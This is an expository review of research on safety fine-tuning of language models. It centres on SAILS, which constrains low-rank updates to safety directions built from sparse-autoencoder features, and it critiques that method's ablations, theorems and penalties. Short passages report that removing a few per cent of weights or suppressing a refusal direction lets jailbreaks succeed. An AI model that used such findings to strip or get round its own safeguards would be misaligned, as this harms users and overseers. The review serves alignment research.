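# Safety performance and interpretability when language model fine-tuning is constrained to interpretable features

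## Background: safety fine-tuning, low-rank updates and interpretable features

Safety fine-tuning trains a language model further so that it refuses harmful requests but still helps with harmless ones. A model that has only learned to continue web text will often answer a request for bomb-making instructions as readily as a request for a recipe. Developers correct this by changing the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. They can then test whether the model refuses, but they usually cannot say what the change in the weights consists of or what else it altered.

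A developer could fine-tune Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, on about 11,500 conversations in which an assistant stayed safe under hostile prompting. An ordinary optimizer would make whatever weight changes lower the training loss. The developer could instead restrict the changes to a few directions inside the model that already have readable labels, such as "Moral judgments and ethical considerations" or "Data privacy and user consent". *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on this model and two larger ones, and calls the labelled method SAILS. The restriction should let a person inspect what changed, but it may also rule out the weight changes that would make the model best at refusing. Safety could therefore be lower than with ordinary training, though it could also be higher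 if the labelled directions happen to be good ones.

### How developers train a model to refuse

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer pairs each harmful prompt with a refusal and trains the model to make that refusal more probable. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) describes this practice as common. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens (word pieces) of the refusal, training maximizes log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + …, summed over all examples. Developers usually mix in harmless requests with helpful answers, because a model trained only on refusals may learn to refuse everything. Wang, Ma and colleagues added one harmless example for every four safety examples.

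In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher, normally with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Wang, Ma and colleagues roughly estimate that this takes 50 to 200 GPU-hours for the nine-billion-parameter Gemma-2-9B, compared with about two for the kind of supervised run described below, which is the alternative they propose.

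Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. It trains the model to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both changes against a frozen copy of the starting model. The loss is −log σ(β[log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)]), where x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred response, y⁻ the rejected one, π the model in training, π₀ the frozen copy, σ the logistic function and β a constant that controls how close π stays to π₀. The preferred response is a refusal for harmful prompts and a helpful answer for harmless ones.

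Each of these methods defines a loss but doesn't specify which weights may change or how, so a developer can in principle combine any of them with a restriction on the update.

### Low-rank updates

The most widely used restriction exists for reasons of cost. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the method of Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, the original weights stay fixed and training fits a small addition to them. For one weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the adapted matrix is

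W' = W + BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is far smaller than d or k. A square matrix with 2,048 rows holds about 4.2 million numbers. With r = 16, B and A together hold 65,536, or 1.6 per cent of that.

An interpretable restriction could enter through the columns of B, because they limit how the adapter can change the layer's output. Given an input x, the layer returns Wx + B(Ax). The product Ax is a list of r numbers, c₁ to c_r, and multiplying B by this list gives c₁b₁ + c₂b₂ + … + c_r b_r, where b₁ to b_r are the columns of B. The adapter can therefore only add a mixture of those columns to the output, whatever the input. If r = 2 and the columns are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the adapter can change the output's first two coordinates but not its third. The matrix A determines how much of each column the adapter adds for a given input.

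Hu and colleagues start with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the adapter has no effect at first. The columns of B therefore get their directions entirely from training. A developer who instead fills B with directions of known meaning knows, at least at the start, what kinds of change the layer can make. But training changes B as well as A, so the columns may turn away from their initial directions unless something holds them fixed. The columns also describe only the layer's immediate output, and later layers can transform what the adapter adds in ways the columns don't describe.

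Those columns often lie in a space that interpretability researchers already study. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer's residual stream as a running sum, in which every block reads a token's current vector and adds its own output to it. An adapter on a matrix that writes into this stream adds its columns to the same sum. Wang, Ma and colleagues place theirs, with r = 16, on the attention block's final matrix.

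### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Most directions in the residual stream have no obvious meaning, and neither do most single neurons. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping, nearly perpendicular directions. One consequence is polysemanticity, where a single neuron responds to several unrelated concepts.

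A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, small network that tries to undo this overlap. Researchers train it on activations from a language model whose weights they leave alone. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. An encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), where σ here stands for a function that sets small or negative values to zero. A decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec. Each entry of f(x) is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training minimizes

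‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁.

The first term rewards faithful reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, a constant λ times the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most activations to zero. He and colleagues instead penalize the number of active features in their SAEs, which are trained on Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

In a toy example, activations have three coordinates and the dictionary holds four features with invented labels and these decoder directions: "declining a request" (1, 0, 0), "personal data" (0, 0.6, 0.8), "chemistry" (0, 1, 0) and "French text" (0, 0, 1). The four concepts share three dimensions, and the second coordinate is polysemantic because it rises for both personal data and chemistry. Given the activation (3, 1.2, 1.6), an encoder that takes its dot product with each direction gets 3, 2, 1.2 and 1.6, in that order. If the encoder sets everything below 1.8 to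 zero, only "declining a request" at 3 and "personal data" at 2 remain. The decoder then recovers the original activation exactly, since 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3, 1.2, 1.6). Three features could also reproduce it, with "declining a request" at 3, "chemistry" at 1.2 and "French text" at 1.6. These feature activations sum to 5.8, compared with 5 for the pair, so the penalty on total activation is lower for the pair.

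Real dictionaries hold tens of thousands of features or more, and reconstruction is never exact. Its quality also varies with depth. When He and colleagues replaced activations in Qwen3-1.7B with SAE reconstructions, the model recovered less of its normal performance in layers 2 to 4 than in the first two layers or the deeper ones. After an SAE is trained, another language model usually labels each feature by reading passages that activate it and proposing a description. Wang, Ma and colleagues took their labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features with automatically generated explanations.

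### Why low-rank safety training looked promising

Two studies suggested that refusal depends on a small part of a model. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, examined 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Erasing that direction from the activations stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, traced safety in two Llama-2 chat models to about 3 per cent of the parameters, or 2.5 per cent of the ranks, in their weights. Removing these regions raised the success rate of attacks from zero to over 90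 per cent and left general ability mostly intact.

If refusal needs only a few directions, a rank-16 fine-tuning update has more than enough capacity for it, and a person could hope to interpret all of those directions. But both groups studied models that already refused, so their results do not show that an unsafe model can learn to refuse through the same few directions. Wei and colleagues also found that freezing the safety-critical weights gave little protection against later fine-tuning that removed the safeguards, perhaps because training created new pathways around the frozen weights.

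Wang, Ma and colleagues take the low-rank findings as their premise and ask why LoRA "consistently underperforms" full fine-tuning on safety. Their measurements support this claim only weakly. For Gemma-2-2B, their judge rated responses safe on 87.6 per cent of prompts with LoRA and 89.2 per cent with full fine-tuning. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 92.0 and 92.8 per cent, and for Gemma-2-9B LoRA was slightly ahead, at 92.4 per cent against 92.2. The gap was larger between these models and the developers' own instruction-tuned releases, which scored 94.6 to 98.2 per cent, but those releases had much more training of other kinds.

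Later research has refined the single-direction account of refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to search for refusal directions and found several independent ones, along with cones of directions that all control refusal. Recognizing harm and declining to help also seem to be separable. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), a paper on multilingual safety, Zhao and colleagues (2025) extracted a separate direction for each and showed that a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found typical cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6 between them. Adding any of the 11 raised refusals of harmful and harmless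 prompts in much the same way, but the manner of refusing differed. Consistent with this, their SAE analysis found a core of features active across many kinds of refusal and others specific to a style or domain.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026), the most recent test of the 2024 result, supports it for the kind of refusals it originally covered. In two models, one direction was enough to control refusals produced by safety training, although several different directions worked about equally well, so none can be singled out as the right one. The low-rank premise therefore still holds for ordinary safety refusals. When models were instructed to refuse harmless questions, however, even five dimensions were not enough to control the refusals.

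Labunets suggests why refusal might be so concentrated, based on a case study of one model with one billion parameters. When many training refusals open with the same token, such as the start of "I'm sorry", the loss on that token pushes the final activations of those examples towards a shared vector. He measures the spread with the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions among which a matrix divides its weight. For the matrix of first-token targets, the stable rank equals one divided by the share of the most common opening, so it is 1 if every refusal begins the same way and 4 if four openings are equally common. More varied openings went with a higher stable rank in the gradients and activation changes, and made refusal harder to remove by erasing one direction. If this holds for larger models, how many directions refusal needs depends partly on how people wrote the training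 data, and a subspace that fits one dataset may be too narrow for another.

### Three senses of "interpretable"

A claim that a safety update is interpretable can mean different things. The weakest version is that the starting directions have labels, so a developer can list the features behind the columns of B and read their descriptions before training. A method can guarantee this by construction, but the labels imply nothing about the trained model.

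Claiming that the final update has labels is stronger, because it requires the columns of B to still lie on or near labelled directions when training ends. Wang, Ma and colleagues concede that training disturbs their subspace, "limiting strict interpretability of final adapted directions". Even if B stayed exactly in place, its labels would describe only what the adapter can add. A, which determines which inputs trigger the addition, would have no labels. A developer might therefore know that the update works through a privacy feature without knowing that it activates at every mention of a person's name.

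For oversight, the most important sense of "interpretable" is that a feature's label correctly predicts its effect on behaviour. For example, strengthening a feature labelled "data privacy" should change responses about private data and leave most others alone. Automatic labels often fall short because they tend to be too broad, matching many passages where the feature is inactive as well as those where it is active. Wang, Ma and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. To partly address it, they amplified 50 safety features together in the original Gemma-2-2B, and the toxicity of its responses to harmful prompts fell. This is good evidence that the features influence safety as a group, but it does not test whether any single label is accurate. Because the experiment used the model before its safety fine-tuning, it also cannot show that the labels still hold afterwards.

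## Building an interpretable safety subspace

Wang and colleagues construct the safety subspace of SAILS before any safety training begins. They run the original model on safe and unsafe responses, find the SAE features whose activity differs most between the two, and turn the decoder directions of those features into the starting columns of B. For Gemma-2-9B, they put the time needed at about 0.12 GPU-hours for recording activations and under a minute for the linear algebra. These figures assume that a suitable SAE already exists. They estimate that training one with 16,000 features takes roughly 1,000 GPU-hours. They used the public SAE collections Gemma Scope for the Gemma models and Llama Scope for Llama-3.1-8B.

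### Choosing layers and a dictionary

The collections hold a separate SAE for each layer, so a developer must first decide which layers to adapt. Wang and colleagues plotted SAE activations for safe and unsafe examples in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. The two groups overlapped in layers 0 to 6, began to separate in layers 7 to 14, separated almost completely in layers 15 to 23 and moved closer again in the last two. The researchers chose to adapt layers 5, 10, 15 and 20. Their rule of thumb is to adapt about a fifth of the layers, all between one fifth and four fifths of the way through the model.

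With these four layers, the judge rated 96.8 per cent of responses safe. Layer 20 alone gave 96.2 per cent, layers 5 and 15 gave 95.4 per cent each, and all 26 layers together gave only 92.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues conclude that layers without safety-relevant information add noise, which fits the drop with all 26. They also conclude that layers 15 and 20 work better than layers 5 and 10, but they give no result for layer 10. Layer 5 matched layer 15 on the safety rate, with only a slightly worse average harm score. Layer 5's result is hard to explain, because safe and unsafe examples hardly separate there, yet a subspace from that layer alone beat ordinary LoRA by 7.8 points. Some of the gain may come from starting B with perpendicular, non-zero columns, regardless of what those columns represent.

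The gap of 0.6 points between layer 20 and the four-layer version is too small to show which is better. Even if the judge scored all 3,297 conversations in the test set, sampling alone would give such a difference a standard error of about 0.45 points, and the paper reports no repeated runs. The best setting's scores in each ablation also exactly match the headline test result. This suggests that the settings were compared on the test set, which would make the winning setting look better than it is.

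Widening the dictionary from 16K to 65K features per layer lowered the safety rate from 96.8 to 94.6 per cent and raised the share of fully compliant responses from 2.6 to 5.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect feature splitting, in which a wide dictionary spreads one concept over several correlated features. That is plausible, but they select the same percentage of features from each dictionary, so the wider one also contributes four times as many directions to the next step.

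### Ranking the features

For each feature i in a chosen layer, the ranking score is

Δᵢ = |mean activation on safe responses − mean activation on unsafe responses|.

Suppose that in the toy dictionary from the background section, "declining a request" averages 3 on safe responses and 0.2 on unsafe ones, "chemistry" averages 0.3 and 1.5, and "French text" averages 0.1 on both. The scores are 2.8, 1.2 and 0. "Chemistry" ranks second because the score is an absolute value, so a feature that is more active in unsafe responses counts as much as one that is more active in safe ones.

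The scores depend on the responses used to compute them. The safe responses appear to be the conversations also used for training, but Wang and colleagues do not list a dataset of unsafe responses, so readers cannot tell how many there were or whether they covered the same subjects as the safe ones.

Their settings keep the top 30 per cent of features. If that means 30 per cent of the dictionary, each layer contributes about 4,900 decoder directions. The residual stream of Gemma-2-2B has only 2,304 dimensions, so these directions could easily span all of it, and the selection alone would restrict very little. Joad and colleagues steered refusal by averaging the decoder directions of the most relevant features. They got their best results with about ten features and found that lower-ranked ones added noise. Nobody could carefully read 4,900 labels per layer either. Wang and colleagues print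 five labelled features as examples, from layers 1, 4, 12, 16 and 18, but none of their three models has an adapter in any of these layers.

### From features to the columns of B

Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces the selected directions to a smaller set. It finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variance, and so on. Wang and colleagues keep enough components to cover 80 per cent of the variance. They report that this takes about 16 components in every model, and they set the adapter's rank to 16.

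PCA merges features that overlap. Suppose "declining a request" has the direction (1, 0, 0) and "apologizing" has (0.8, 0.6, 0). The direction halfway between them, (0.95, 0.32, 0), accounts for 90 per cent of their combined squared length. That passes the threshold, so PCA keeps only this direction, which neither label fits exactly. Standard PCA software first subtracts the average vector, which here would leave only the difference between the two features and discard what they share. The paper does not specify which version it uses, although the choice matters less when there are many vectors pointing in varied directions.

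PCA also does not use the ranking scores. If all decoder vectors have the same length, a feature with a score of 2.8 has no more influence than one that was barely selected. The components are therefore the directions that many selected features share, which may not be the ones that best distinguish safe from unsafe responses. Sixteen components is surprisingly few if 4,900 directions went in, because they would cover only about 2 per cent of the variance if the directions were unrelated. Either the selected directions cluster very tightly or the 30 per cent refers to a smaller pool.

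A QR decomposition then produces perpendicular columns of length 1. PCA components already have this property, so the step mainly supplies a basis for all the other dimensions, which is needed for the optional penalty on leaving the subspace. Finally, Wang and colleagues multiply the 16 columns by 0.1 and place them in B. A starts with random numbers, as in ordinary LoRA, but B is no longer zero, so training starts from a slightly altered model that already adds random mixtures of the chosen directions to its activations.

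Wang and colleagues do not make entirely clear which matrices receive this treatment. The settings list only the attention block's output matrix, and the paper gives the size of an adapter as 2rd parameters per layer, where d is the model's width. For Gemma-2-2B this is about 74,000 per layer, or 0.01 per cent of the model for four layers, but the paper reports training 0.24 per cent. If the larger figure is right, the model has adapters elsewhere too, and the paper describes no labelled starting directions for those.

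The rank ablation should show how many dimensions a safety subspace needs. A judge model scored each response from 1 (complete refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Scores of 1 and 2 counted as safe, and a score of 5 counted as high-risk.

| Rank | Safe | High-risk | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.2% | 13.0% | 1.58 |
| 4 | 91.5% | 11.2% | 1.27 |
| 8 | 92.2% | 8.6% | 1.21 |
| 16 | 96.8% | 2.6% | 1.17 |
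| 32 | 92.4% | 6.6% | 1.18 |

Wang and colleagues interpret this as a safety subspace of about 16 dimensions, with noise beyond that. But some of the figures cannot be right. The safe and high-risk shares add up to 102.7 per cent at rank 4 and 100.8 per cent at rank 8, although no response can be both. At rank 32, if 6.6 per cent of responses scored 5, the average would be at least 1.26, not the reported 1.18. The rows for ranks 1 and 16 are consistent, and they differ by 10.6 points. But a rank-1 adapter has fewer labelled directions and also a sixteenth of the trainable parameters, and either could explain the difference. Results for ordinary LoRA at each rank would help separate these causes, but the paper reports them only for rank 16.

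### The recovery theorems

Wang and colleagues also argue mathematically that an SAE finds the right subspace where simpler methods cannot. They model an activation as h = Ws + ξ, where s lists how active each of N concepts is, the columns of W are the concepts' directions, and ξ is noise. N exceeds the number of dimensions of h, as superposition requires. Of these concepts, r ≥ 2 are relevant to safety, and their directions w₁ to w_r span the true safety subspace S.

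If a method returns an estimate Ŝ, its recovery error is E = ‖P_Ŝ − P_S‖_F. Here P is the matrix that projects vectors onto a subspace, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The error is 0 when the two subspaces coincide and √32, or about 5.7, for two 16-dimensional subspaces at right angles. The theorems rest on four assumptions:

- Each safety-relevant concept differs in average activity between safe and unsafe responses by at least some δ > 0, and every other concept differs by exactly 0.
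- Each concept has its own SAE feature, which responds to it with at least a minimum strength. Responses to other concepts (cross-talk) and the encoder's error stay within fixed limits.
- The safety directions are linearly independent. The smallest singular value of the matrix that holds them, which falls towards 0 as they become dependent, is at least σ₀.
- The decoder direction of each safety feature lies within a distance ν of the concept's true direction.

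Theorem 1 concerns a method without an SAE, which subtracts the average unsafe activation from the average safe one and returns the line through the result. Its error is exactly √(r−1), however many examples it uses. Theorem 2 concerns a method that selects the SAE features whose average difference exceeds a threshold and returns the span of their decoder directions. If cross-talk is low enough, its error is at most

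2√r·ν / (σ₀ − √r·ν).

By Theorem 3, for any target error t below √(r−1), the SAE method meets the target if ν < tσ₀/(√r(2+t)), while the other method's error stays at √(r−1).

The case r = 2 illustrates why the first result holds. Let the safety directions be w₁ = (1, 0, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1, 0), and suppose the average activity of the two concepts differs by 2 and 1. The mean difference is then 2w₁ + w₂ = (2, 1, 0), which spans only a line within the correct plane. In the first two coordinates, the projection onto the line has rows (0.8, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.2), and the projection onto the plane has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). The absolute differences between their entries are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. The squares of these differences sum to 1, so the error is √1 = 1, which equals √(r−1). An SAE with exact decoder directions would return both w₁ and w₂, so its error would be zero.

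The strength of the second theorem's guarantee depends on ν. With r = 16 and σ₀ = 0.5, a ν of 0.05 gives a bound of 0.4/0.3, or about 1.33, and a ν of 0.01 gives 0.08/0.46, or about 0.17. Both are well below the √15 ≈ 3.87 of the single-direction method. But the bound rises quickly with ν, passing 3.87 at about 0.082, and there is no bound once ν reaches 0.125. For directions of length 1, a distance of 0.125 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.992. A decoder direction with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the true one has a ν of about 0.45, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it.

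Nobody can measure ν in a real language model because the true directions are unknown, but in synthetic data researchers choose them. The usual test, described in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), pairs each true direction with a decoder column to maximise total cosine similarity, then averages the similarities of the pairs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) found that three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features in such data, despite explaining about 71 per cent of the variance. At that rate, an SAE would recover one or two of 16 safety concepts. Real safety concepts could be easier to recover than the average synthetic feature, but good reconstruction is not evidence that they are.

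SAILS also departs from the procedure in Theorem 2, whose proof first shows that a suitable threshold selects exactly the r safety features. The algorithm instead keeps a fixed share of the dictionary and compresses it with PCA. Every superfluous direction adds to the error (adding m perpendicular dimensions to a perfect S gives an error of √m), and no theorem covers what PCA then discards. The bound therefore applies to an idealised version of the method that produced the 96.8 per cent result.

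### Several raw differences instead of one

The proof of Theorem 1 relies only on the mean difference lying in S and on one vector spanning one dimension, so the same floor would appear in a network where every neuron stood for a single concept. The theorem therefore has little to do with polysemanticity, although Wang and colleagues present it as the reason that disentangling features is "necessary rather than merely helpful". In the ACL version, they concede that the limit is specific to the method that returns one direction, and add that larger constructions from raw activations would still have interference between concepts. Their earlier preprint states the theorem without this concession.

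A developer can remove the floor by computing one mean difference per category of harm. With the same w₁ and w₂ as in the example above, safe and unsafe responses might differ by (2, 0.5, 0) on prompts about weapons and by (0.5, 2, 0) on prompts about private data. Four times the first vector minus the second is (7.5, 0, 0), which points along w₁, and four times the second minus the first points along w₂. The two differences therefore span the plane, and the error is 0 without an SAE. This fails if the categories involve the two concepts in the same proportions. For example, a second difference of (1, 0.25, 0) would add nothing because it is half the first. In general, recovering r dimensions requires at least r categories with sufficiently different mixtures of concepts.

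Within this model, the argument still fails when concepts interfere. Under the first assumption, every such difference lies exactly in S, however much the concepts overlap. With finite data, each difference contains sampling noise. The perturbation theorem behind the SAE bound then gives a bound of the same form for the raw method, with the noise in place of the decoder error. The noise shrinks as the developer collects more responses, but ν does not, because it is a property of the SAE. The developer can use the raw differences to locate the plane, but they don't provide labels for the concepts in it.

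Much of the evidence on whether real models have enough distinct mean differences is encouraging. The 11 refusal directions of Joad and colleagues are mean differences, each computed from 32 prompts per class, and several pairs are close to perpendicular. Combining the activations of refusal-related SAE features reproduced these directions, typically with cosines of 0.85 to 0.97. The separate directions for recognizing harm and for refusing are also mean differences, and *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports a cosine of only about 0.1 between them in Llama 2. But their separation varies by layer in Llama-3.1-8B, where *HARC* (2026) found that they nearly coincide at middle depth and separate most in the late layers.

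Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared harmful requests with questions about the model itself, such as requests for its system prompt. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the directions that separate each kind from neutral questions lie about 75 degrees apart. The angle alone means little, because they fitted these directions to ten prompts per category in a space of 3,584 dimensions, where some direction will always separate the groups perfectly. Their intervention, which added the raw mean difference for harmful requests to the model's activations on questions about itself, is more convincing. The model still refused, but words about danger and illegality rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.16 when they added random directions of the same size. The reverse intervention had a much weaker effect. Two raw differences can therefore carry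 different information, although questions about a system prompt are not really a category of harm.

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), by contrast, trains a separate linear classifier for each kind of harm and finds that, in all but one layer, a single direction accounts for at least 95 per cent of the variance among the classifiers' directions. If the mean differences for kinds of harm were equally alike, adding categories would recover little beyond the first. But the safety subspace might then have few important dimensions, and a single raw difference would miss little. Joad and colleagues' results may differ because their categories include refusals unrelated to harm, such as refusals of incomplete requests.

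A direct test of Wang and colleagues' argument would start B from 16 raw mean differences, orthonormalized and scaled in the same way. They instead compared SAILS with random starts and with starts derived from the model's own weights, neither of which uses information about safety. A second useful control would replace the trained SAE with a partly random one. Korznikov and colleagues built such baselines and found that they nearly matched trained SAEs on standard measures, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing.

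### When other differences enter the subspace

The hardest assumption to accept is that every concept unrelated to safety has a difference of exactly 0. Unsafe answers to dangerous questions tend to be longer than refusals and contain more technical vocabulary and step-by-step instructions, while refusals contain more apologies and first-person sentences. Wang and colleagues come close to making the assumption true by definition, since they call a concept safety-relevant if its activity differs systematically between the classes. Length and list formatting would then count as safety concepts, and the theorems would guarantee recovery of a subspace that includes them. If "safety-relevant" has its ordinary meaning, the assumption is false for almost any real pair of datasets.

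Suppose we add a third concept, "numbered lists", to the earlier example, with the direction (0, 0, 1) and a difference of 3, while the two safety concepts keep their differences of 2 and 1. An SAE method that keeps the top two features now returns lists and the first safety concept but misses the second. Its error is √2, or about 1.41, even with perfect decoder directions. Keeping all three features lowers the error to 1, but the adapter then starts with a column for list formatting. The error of the single raw difference also rises, to about 1.51. Raw differences by category would have the same problem, because unsafe answers about weapons and about private data may both contain lists.

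Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, offer broader evidence that safety does not separate cleanly from the rest of what a model learns. They identified the main directions in which alignment or safety training had changed the weights of five Llama and Qwen models. They fine-tuned the models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions. Both kinds of training were more effective along the supposed safety directions than along random directions that preserved as much of the update. Removing the safety directions from a mixed update reduced harmfulness, but it reduced mathematical ability by a similar amount.

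They found no distinct region in the activations either. The main directions for mathematics prompts and harmful prompts overlapped more than chance would predict, and sometimes more than those for two different sets of harmful prompts. The activation result is weaker evidence against SAILS, because the main directions mostly reflect what all text has in common, and two sets of activations can share them while their averages still differ along a minor direction. The weight experiments, however, suggest that training along a "safety" direction can also change much else.

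Unlike raw differences, labels offer a partial remedy, because a person who sees "numbered lists" among the selected features can remove it. Wang and colleagues had a language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, read the labels and judge which features concern safety. But their published algorithm selects features by difference alone, and they do not report how many of the selected features passed this check. A developer could also reduce the problem by comparing safe and unsafe responses to the same prompts, matched for length and format. The responses can never match completely, because a harmful answer has to contain details, such as the chemistry, that a refusal leaves out.

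## Holding training close to chosen features

A developer who has filled B with safety directions must still decide how firmly to hold it in the safety subspace during training. The loosest option is initialization-only, in which B starts in the subspace but the ordinary training loss can then move it anywhere. A penalty raises the loss when B leaves the subspace, but training will still move B out if that reduces the ordinary loss by more than the penalty adds. The strictest option prevents B from leaving, either by freezing it or by projecting it back into the subspace after every step. Wang and colleagues used initialization-only for their main results and tested a penalty in an ablation, where safety was slightly lower. They did not test a frozen or projected B.

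### The SAILS penalty

The penalty acts on the hidden state h, a token's residual-stream vector at an adapted layer. Let U hold the 16 columns that span that layer's safety subspace, before SAILS scales them by 0.1. The part of h outside the subspace is h − UUᵀh. The penalty L_sub is the squared length of this part, averaged over the adapted layers, and training minimizes

L = L_LM + λL_sub,

where L_LM is the ordinary language-modelling loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

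Only a little of h comes from the adapter, and the rest is everything else the model represents about the text at that point. In Gemma-2-2B the subspace covers 16 of 2,304 dimensions, so most information about grammar, topic and facts lies outside it. The penalty is therefore large before training starts, even though B is still exactly in the subspace. Training can lower the penalty only by shrinking content that mostly has nothing to do with safety.

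The penalty can push B out of the safety subspace. Take the activation (3, 1.2, 1.6) from the background section, and let the subspace contain only the direction for "declining a request", (1, 0, 0). The penalty is then 1.2² + 1.6² = 4, all from "personal data". Suppose B has one column, b = (0.1, 0, 0), with a weight of 1 for this input. The gradient of the penalty with respect to b is 2 × (0, 1.2, 1.6) = (0, 2.4, 3.2), so a gradient descent step of size 0.01 changes b to (0.1, −0.024, −0.032). The column now cancels a little of the personal-data content and has turned about 22 degrees away from the safety direction.

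If the column's weight were unrelated to the rest of the content, these pushes would cancel over many inputs and the penalty would hold B in place as intended. But A computes the weight from the same text, so the weight and the content are probably related. Wang and colleagues nevertheless report that B ended up only about a quarter as far from its starting directions with the penalty as without it. Either the pushes mostly cancelled in practice, or the code penalizes something narrower than the published formula does, such as the adapter's own output.

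λ determines how much unrelated content the penalty suppresses. If λ is small, the language-modelling loss dominates and preserves that content, because the model needs it to predict the next word. If λ is large, training removes some of it, although a rank-16 adapter can cancel content in at most 16 directions per layer. Wang and colleagues' table of hyperparameters lists the rank, learning rate, dropout and initialization scale, but not λ. They also report only safety scores for the penalized version, so readers cannot check whether its capability fell.

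One fix is to compare h with h₀, the hidden state of the frozen original model on the same text, and penalize only the part of h − h₀ outside the subspace. This penalty is close to zero when training starts and excludes content already in h₀. It also covers indirect effects, such as a change in layer 10 caused by the adapter in layer 5. But it would also penalize harmless changes outside the subspace that later layers can produce from a change along a safety direction.

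### Constraining the adapter directly

A penalty on B itself does not depend on the text. The part of B outside the subspace is B − UUᵀB, and the penalty p is the sum of its squared entries. The penalty is zero at the start, and its gradient always pulls B back towards the subspace. For the displaced column above, p is 0.024² + 0.032² = 0.0016. The penalty also limits how far the adapter's output can leave the subspace, because the part outside is never longer than √p times the length of Ax.

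Because this limit includes Ax, the penalty can shrink without any change to the model. For example, halving every entry of B and doubling every entry of A leaves the product BA, and therefore the model, unchanged but cuts the penalty to a quarter. A developer can prevent this by penalizing the part of BA outside the subspace instead. Even then, the penalty only discourages departure from the subspace, and someone has to measure the final adapter to find out how far it departs.

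Freezing B and training only A guarantees that the adapter's immediate output lies exactly in the safety subspace for every input, and that each column of B keeps its starting direction. It also cuts the number of trainable parameters by about half. Freezing B is no more restrictive than projecting it back onto the subspace after every step. Any update confined to the subspace has the form UM for some matrix M with 16 rows, and SAILS starts with B = 0.1U, so training can reach that update with A = 10M.

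The drawback is that training cannot correct the subspace if its construction missed a direction that refusal needs. A finding that Wang and colleagues cite suggests that this could be serious. They report that Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed that B matters more than A in LoRA, and that A can stay at its random starting values. Wang and colleagues use this to justify constructing B carefully, but it is also a reason to worry about not training B, though perhaps less so when B starts from well-chosen directions.

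The guarantee covers only matrices whose adapters have a frozen B. An ordinary adapter elsewhere in the same model could still write in any direction. The guarantee also does not make the columns easier to interpret, because PCA has merged the labelled features.

Developers can also project an update onto an unlabeled subspace. Wang and colleagues describe Safe LoRA (Hsu and colleagues, 2024), which derives its safety subspace from differences between sets of model weights. Such a projection restricts the update as firmly as one built from SAE features, but nobody can tell from it which concepts the update uses.

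### Feature-level constrained Preference Optimization

SAE features can also constrain preference training. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced Feature-level constrained Preference Optimization (FPO), which modifies the DPO loss. With x, y⁺, y⁻, π, π₀ and β as in the background section, the FPO loss is

−log σ(β[r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)] − δ), where r(y) = log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) / |y|

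and |y| is the number of tokens in the response. Without the division by length and the constraint term δ, this is DPO.

The constraint term measures how far the model's features have moved from those of the reference model π₀. For each response, Yin and colleagues average every feature's activation over the tokens, once for each model. They then compute D(y), the mean squared difference between the two models over the features that are most active in either. The term is

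δ = αβ[D(y⁻) − D(y⁺)],

where α sets the strength and training treats D(y⁺) as a constant. Lowering D(y⁻) lowers the loss, so the constraint holds features steady on rejected responses and leaves them free to change on preferred ones.

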